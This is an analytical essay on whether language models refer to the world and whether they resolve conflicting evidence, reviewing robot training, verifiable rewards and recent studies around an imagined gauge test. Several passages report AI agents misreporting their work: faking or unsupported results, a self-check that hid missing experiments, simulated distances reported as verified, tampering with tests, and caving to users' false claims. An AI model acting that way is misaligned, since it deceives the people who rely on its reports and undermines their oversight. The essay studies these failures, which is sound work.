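Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They consider them unnecessary because training towards accuracy can give a text-trained model's states the function of carrying information about the world. They consider them insufficient because engineers can add a camera or a body without any training of that kind. They give three main examples:

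- CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from photographs with captions. Its training made the vectors for each matching pair more similar and those for mismatched pairs less similar. If somebody had captioned a picture of a plastic coconut "coconut", CLIP would have done well to match the two.
- Flamingo connects an image network to an existing language model whose weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this links words with images but adds nothing to whatever referential grounding the language model already had.
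- In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke instructions down into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded.

They seem right about SayCan, because the language model would not have changed even if the robot had dropped every object it picked up.

Their doubts about CLIP are less convincing. Most photographs with "coconut" in the caption show coconuts, so a network that detects coconuts will match more photographs to their captions. Their own argument about text is similar: training to predict text can favour states that track whatever produced the text. A text-only explanation is harder to defend for CLIP, because the pattern in the photograph came from the fruit. Flamingo's language model doesn't change during training, but its connection to the vision network does, and that connection might acquire the function of carrying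 information about what is in the picture.

### Learning to put a coconut in a bowl

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat some newer robot models as a different case, because their training combines perception, movement and success. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post, the examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. The training data for these models include images, language, the positions of the robot's own parts, records of movements and descriptions of tasks. A common way to use such data is imitation:

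1. A person steers a robot arm to put a coconut in a bowl.
2. At each moment, the system records the camera image, the positions of the arm's joints, the instruction ("Put the coconut in the bowl") and the movement *a* that the person chose.
3. The model receives everything except *a* and outputs a movement *â*.
4. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference |*â* − *a*|².

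The robot then moves, the camera takes a new image, and the model outputs another movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this kind of training preserves some internal states because they help the robot bring about a result in the world.

However, the formula compares the model's movement with a person's, without measuring where the coconut ends up. If the person had kept missing the bowl, the model would have learned to miss it too. So imitation is more like predicting text than it first appears. Success still affects the model if developers keep only the demonstrations that worked, but it does so through their choices. The effect is more direct if the robot practises by itself and receives a reward whenever the coconut lands in the bowl. Training would then preserve a state that tracks the coconut's position because it guides the gripper to the right place.

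Such a state would be about where this object is now, which the model could not learn from reading alone. But the state might represent the object only as a round thing to grip, not as a coconut, because a plastic coconut of the same size and weight would earn the same reward. Robot training can therefore give a model new states that track the objects around it, while doing little to strengthen the link between its concept of a coconut and the fruit. Chalmers also cites work showing that brief training can adapt a text-trained model's representations for controlling a body, which suggests that the model had already learned much of the structure of those representations from text.

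### Rewards for checked answers

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces several answers to a problem *x*, and the checker gives each one a reward *R*, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simple method then changes the model's weights in the direction

Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) ∇ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*),

where *y*ᵢ is the *i*th answer, *R̄* is the average reward and ∇ gives the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the answer's log probability. If two of eight answers are right, *R̄* is 0.25. Each right answer then gets a push of 0.75 towards being more likely, and each wrong one a push of 0.25 towards being less likely.

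The formula is the same whatever the answers are about, so any connection with coconuts has to come from how the checker decides on *R*. One way to test for a connection is to ask what would happen to the rewards if coconuts began to sink:

| Model's answer | What earns the reward | If coconuts began to sink |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Every step follows the rules | No change |
| A program | Its outputs match those in the tests | No change until somebody rewrote the tests |
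| A prediction about a coconut in a tank | It matches a sensor's reading | The opposite prediction would earn the reward |

A proof checker accepts "All coconuts float, and this is a coconut, so this floats." It would also accept the argument with "nail" in place of "coconut". Training on proofs can make a model reason more reliably about coconuts, but it can't affect which fruit the word refers to. Mathematical concepts may be an exception. If a prime number is whatever meets the formal definition, a checker can test claims about primes using the definition alone, without reference to the physical world. But somebody still has to enter the definition correctly, or the checker will reward valid proofs about some other kind of number.

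Running a program is a physical event, but the reward in training usually depends on whether the output matches what a person expected. If the person who wrote the tests believed that coconuts sink, programs that gave that answer would be rewarded. Some programs, though, change the computer in ways that a checker can inspect. If the task is to delete a file, for example, the checker can test whether the file is still on the disk. The reward then depends on the file itself, so this training could give a model's states the function of tracking files. A model trained mainly on such tasks may be more likely to have a grounded concept of a file than of a coconut.

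A laboratory can make the reward depend on almost any physical thing. Suppose the model predicts whether each of the 200 tins will float, and a machine then drops the tin into a tank and records the result. The reward now depends on that result and no longer on what the brochure said. Training would favour internal states because they carry information about the tins, which would meet both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. The word "float" in the model's output may have referred to floating all along because people use it that way, in which case training only makes the model's use of it more accurate. But an internal state that had tracked only what people write about tins could come to be about the tins themselves.

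The sensor raises the same problem as human raters. If it wrongly recorded every shiny tin as floating, training would favour states that tracked shininess. Weighing each tin as well would expose many of these errors, because polishing a tin hardly changes its weight. The reward also has to come from fresh measurements, because the tins can change. If someone emptied out the sand, last year's answer key would still reward "sinks", even though a new test in the tank would reward "floats". After training, however, a new reading can affect the model's answers only if the model receives and uses it.

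## Do models correct themselves when the evidence conflicts?

A model can receive a new reading and still answer as if nothing had changed. In Haugeland's view, thought answers to the world only if the thinker treats a conflict between findings as something to put right. Someone who didn't care about such conflicts "couldn't possibly be a scientist", Haugeland told Pagondiotis. Researchers can't observe caring, but they can observe whether an agent takes the steps that a caring person would take:

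1. Notice that two findings can't both be right.
2. Look for the faulty one.
3. Repair the fault, along with anything that relied on it.
4. If every repair fails, question the standard that made the findings conflict.

### Two gauges and a hundred litres

An imaginary test illustrates how to score these steps. An agent controls two sealed tanks with a pump between them. Tank A holds 100 litres of water and tank B is empty. The agent pumps 40 litres from A to B. The gauges then show 60 litres in tank A and 44 litres in tank B. The total is now 104 litres, but pumping shouldn't add water. Nobody has told the agent to look for faults.

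In the first version of the test, gauge B reads 10% too high. The agent can discover this by swapping the gauges. Gauge B now shows 66 litres in tank A, and gauge A shows 40 in tank B. Gauge A's two readings add up to 100 and gauge B's to 110, so gauge B is faulty. The agent needs the conservation law to work this out, because without it a total of 110 would be as acceptable as 100.

In the second version, the tanks are in a simulated world where pumping really does add 10%. The first readings are again 60 and 44, but swapping the gauges makes no difference. If the agent can't find a leak either, it should give up the law.

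| Response to the readings of 60 and 44 | Score if gauge B is faulty | Score if pumping adds water |
|---|---|---|
| Reports both readings without comment | 0 | 0 |
| Alters a reading so that the total is 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the extra 4 litres and carries on | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrates gauge B without testing it | 1 | 1 |
| Swaps the gauges and says correctly whether one is faulty, but does nothing more | 2 | 2 |
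| Swaps the gauges, recalibrates gauge B and corrects earlier results | 3 | 1 |
| Swaps the gauges, looks for a leak and gives up the law | 1 | 3 |

An agent that always blames its instruments can do well only in the first version, and one that gives up laws too easily can do well only in the second. Recalibrating gauge B without testing it earns only one point even when the gauge is faulty, because the agent would have done the same if the gauge were working. Researchers would also need some runs in which nothing is wrong, to catch agents that report a problem every time.

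### Memory against evidence

The text a model is given can conflict with what it learned in training. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) recorded models' answers to questions, then gave them passages that supported or contradicted those answers. When told to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage supported it, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. GPT-5.2 also didn't reliably follow the opposite instruction, to rely only on the passage, and did about 31 points worse when the passage was an implausible contradiction.

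GPT-5.2 therefore used both sources, regardless of which one it was supposed to use. Deferring to a plausible passage may be sensible, since the questions came from collections in which more than one answer was acceptable. The model had to choose one option, so the test could not show whether it would have investigated the disagreement.

In some conflicts, the new information is clearly right. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training and let the models search for them. Accuracy on direct questions ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%, so the models usually gave the current answer. Many of the failures happened because the models didn't read the pages. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, one model searched once, opened no page and said yes, although someone else had taken over five months earlier. On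 50 claims about sport, Google's Gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the page was already in the prompt.

Walters and colleagues also examined the activations of three models as they answered questions about footballers who had changed clubs. When Qwen3-8b gave an outdated answer, the new club typically ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last few. The evidence had apparently affected the activations without determining the answer. The researchers did not intervene on those activations, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

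Zhang and Li (2026) came closer to the gauge test in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* They gave AI agents data on gene activity in single cells, with questions such as which gene identifies a certain cell type. They then ran the same agents with the relevant evidence removed, and with the data altered to support a different answer. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models were 95% accurate on the original data, but 83% accurate with no data. They followed the altered evidence in only 61% of runs. In just 41%, they answered correctly on the original data, reacted when the evidence was missing and followed it when it was altered.

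Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so they failed at the first step. A biologist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but these runs gave no such reason. The agents could analyse the data. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. What the models already knew about the genes seems to have made them less likely to follow the evidence.

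The question format was partly responsible. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent pointed out that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left". When the questions included an option for insufficient data, Claude agents gave the original answer less than half as often after the evidence for it had been removed.

Models do much better when revising a belief is the whole task. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, calculated exactly how much new data should change a probability and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of data. Their failures on other tasks are therefore unlikely to come from an inability to do this calculation.

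*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes models that believed a user over numerical sensor readings, although the readings were correct in every case. The problem was specific to numbers. The paper argues that this rules out healthy caution about faulty sensors, because a model that doubted the sensor should have doubted it whatever the format of the data. An agent with this problem might never compare the two gauges.

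### Giving way under pressure

A user who disagrees without offering evidence gives the model no new information about whether a claim is true. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five well-established claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. The user appealed to friendship or argued that a model trained on text cannot really know anything. All the models initially rejected the false claims, but Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every one give in.

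The later models mostly resisted the appeals to friendship but were more vulnerable to arguments about knowledge. They would concede that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data, and then treat that concession as a reason to doubt that the Earth is round. A person can say, "I can't answer your argument, but the Earth is still round." According to Sokol and colleagues, no model responded this way at the point where it gave in.

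This result shows that such conversations exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The conversations lasted 20 turns, and Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving in at a turn if it did so in any of five attempts. They also counted suspending judgement as giving in, though it is a much smaller mistake than asserting that the Earth is flat. In some attempts the model later went back to the truth.

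*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports how often five models that process images as well as text adopted a user's wrong answer under pressure. The most effective of the five kinds of pressure made them do so 51.69% of the time in longer conversations. At first, an appeal to authority worked better than an appeal to other people's opinions, but it worked less well than that appeal when the user kept up the pressure.

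A model that changes its answer may never have had good grounds for the first one. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore counts a change as true sycophancy only if the first answer was correct. This helps, but a first answer can be correct by luck. Asking the question several times before applying any pressure would better test whether the model had good grounds for its answer.

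### Anomalies that agents leave alone

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared how agents respond to explicit tool errors and to wrong values that arrive without an error message, like readings from a faulty gauge. Six models carried out tasks such as booking travel, and Kraishan made one of their tools fail partway through. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had changed nothing, although some of those reports were of genuine errors in the simulated environment. The models were small or fairly old, so the gap between the two kinds of fault is more informative than the rates.

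Models often notice evidence that they are wrong and carry on anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that had gone wrong and found 68 in which the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the mistake's effects appeared. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. One agent, assigned to verify distances to gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Since these were all faulty runs, the figures leave out cases where an agent caught a mistake early enough to prevent any harm.

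In the same paper, when agents did respond, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. In the gauge test, this would be like pumping the water back and trying again with the same gauge.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits in more than 25,000 runs by research agents. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the runs analysed, and in 26% they revised a belief because a result had refuted it. They seldom tested one hypothesis in several independent ways, which in Haugeland's account lets findings "gang up on" a mistake. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all from 2024 or 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the steps in the agents' reasoning, including its own.

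Cui (2026) planted false results in *InquiTree*, a simulation based on 30 neuroscience papers. When asked directly whether a false result was valid, many models did about as well as guessing. During a longer investigation, they sometimes repeated the experiment in response to fewer than 50% of the false results. Cui interprets the lower figure as a loss of critical judgement under load, but the two figures aren't comparable. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, but an agent in the investigation could also explore a new topic or draw a conclusion instead of repeating the experiment. An agent that became suspicious one step later also counted as having missed the false result.

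The last step, questioning the framework, is the hardest to test, because models have read about the failures of real theories. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes, secretly changed one law of physics in 14 of the 15 rooms, and gave the models no task except to explore. To be credited with a discovery, a model had to state the altered law correctly and support it with experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra did this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also stated the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but never with adequate evidence.

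In one room, an invisible force pushed a red ball north, except for a short time after the agent pushed or threw something. GPT-6-Astra saw the ball start moving by itself, postponed its planned experiment and worked out the rule. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but continued with its original plan. Being ready to see anomalies is not enough either. In the room with ordinary physics, Yang and colleagues' AI judge rejected 36.1% of the reports for claiming that a law had changed or giving unsupported explanations.

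Telling models what to look for helps. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might differ and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) told 11 models from the start that the laws of the simulated worlds might differ from ours. The best models succeeded in about half of the 22 worlds but consistently failed where the explanation involved something hidden, such as invisible particles.

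The contrast is greater still in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), where the language model's only task was to find faults. It examined 24 medical prediction programs, each with one planted flaw, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Kraishan, however, found that adding a line to the prompt asking agents to check each result made no difference. At least some models seem much better at finding faults when that is their main task than at suspecting them during other work, where a general reminder to check may do little.

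### Tampering with the check

Altering a reading so that the tanks hold 100 litres hides the conflict without resolving it. Coding agents face a similar temptation when they can't make a program pass its tests, because they may be able to change the tests or write code that recognises them. ImpossibleBench, which Zhang and Li mention as a related experiment, gives agents tests that contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. An honest agent should report the contradiction.

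In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers on open problems that scientists had chosen. An AI judge compared the papers with the agents' code and records, and 114 of the 135 papers failed its integrity check. In 85 of them, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Two presented results as calculated when the agent had typed them into the code. One failed item was enough to fail a paper, but GPT-6-Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers.

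One agent, Claude Fable 5, checked its work in a way that couldn't reveal its mistake. It had planned to run some experiments at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that the experiments were complete, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments were missing. This looks more like carelessness than tampering. Lee and colleagues found lenient checking of this general kind in 58 of the 64 runs they inspected by hand.

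### Why do models make things up?

A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Adam Kalai and three co-authors argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and scoring reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* on average, so guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, guessing scores better on average only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. This explanation fits Zhang and Li's finding that Claude agents often stopped choosing an unsupported answer once they had another option.

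Mácha (2026) instead argues in *Language Without Propositions* that models represent the meanings of tokens but don't represent whole claims as true or false, so truth can't constrain what they output. Even a model trained only on true sentences could combine parts of them into a false one. Mácha proposes building simple claims into the model's basic vectors.

The proposal may be useful, but the diagnosis seems too strong. In an experiment by Burns and colleagues, a probe still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after the model's own answers became less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues showed that such probes can detect something other than truth. Still, the Burns result and the football clubs in Walters and colleagues' study suggest that a model may sometimes represent the right answer but not use it. A model that represented its own uncertainty well might also guess if guessing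 were rewarded.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination relative to a reference world, which the evaluator specifies, and a policy for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false given that world and policy. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, and a model answers that he is fictional and has no address. That answer is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence, but not if the real world does.

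This is more a definition than an explanation, since it doesn't identify what in a model's training or design produces hallucinations. It also assumes that someone has already decided which source to trust, whereas Haugeland's requirement concerns how a thinker makes that decision. A model could avoid hallucinating about the tanks by following the policy "gauge A overrides gauge B", without ever finding out which gauge was faulty.

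### Commitment or trained conformity?

If a future model reliably earns full marks on both versions of the gauge test, it may have the commitment Haugeland described. It may instead investigate discrepancies because developers rewarded it for doing so, following that norm as it might follow a rule about polite greetings.

Behaviour can rule out some kinds of conformity. Researchers could invent a conserved quantity, have the user insist that both gauges are fine, and lower the model's score for reporting a fault. A model that had only learned to please its users would accept the total of 104. Sokol and colleagues similarly suggest that resistance would be superficial if it were limited to familiar challenges, but would count as real persistence if it extended to new ones, whatever kind of training produced it.

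But training could also teach a model a very general norm of resolving conflicts, even when that requires some sacrifice. Such a model would behave just as a committed one would, so no behavioural test could distinguish them. Knowing that the model learned the norm in training doesn't settle whether it is committed either, because scientists also learn from teachers to take anomalies seriously, and their colleagues reward them for it. Only Haugeland's claim that the outcome has to matter to the thinker would still separate the two. Failure is easier to interpret, because a model that ignores most conflicts lacks the commitment and hasn't fully learned the norm.

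Many people would not get full marks either. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines, and about a third of their answers matched those of a group that unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer. Some chemists claimed that phlogiston had negative weight rather than give up the theory. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would more often hold on to a claim while admitting that they couldn't answer the argument against it, but they didn't test any people. Someone whose job was to copy down readings all day might well write "60" and "44" without questioning them. That person would still be referring to water, and so might a model that failed the test.
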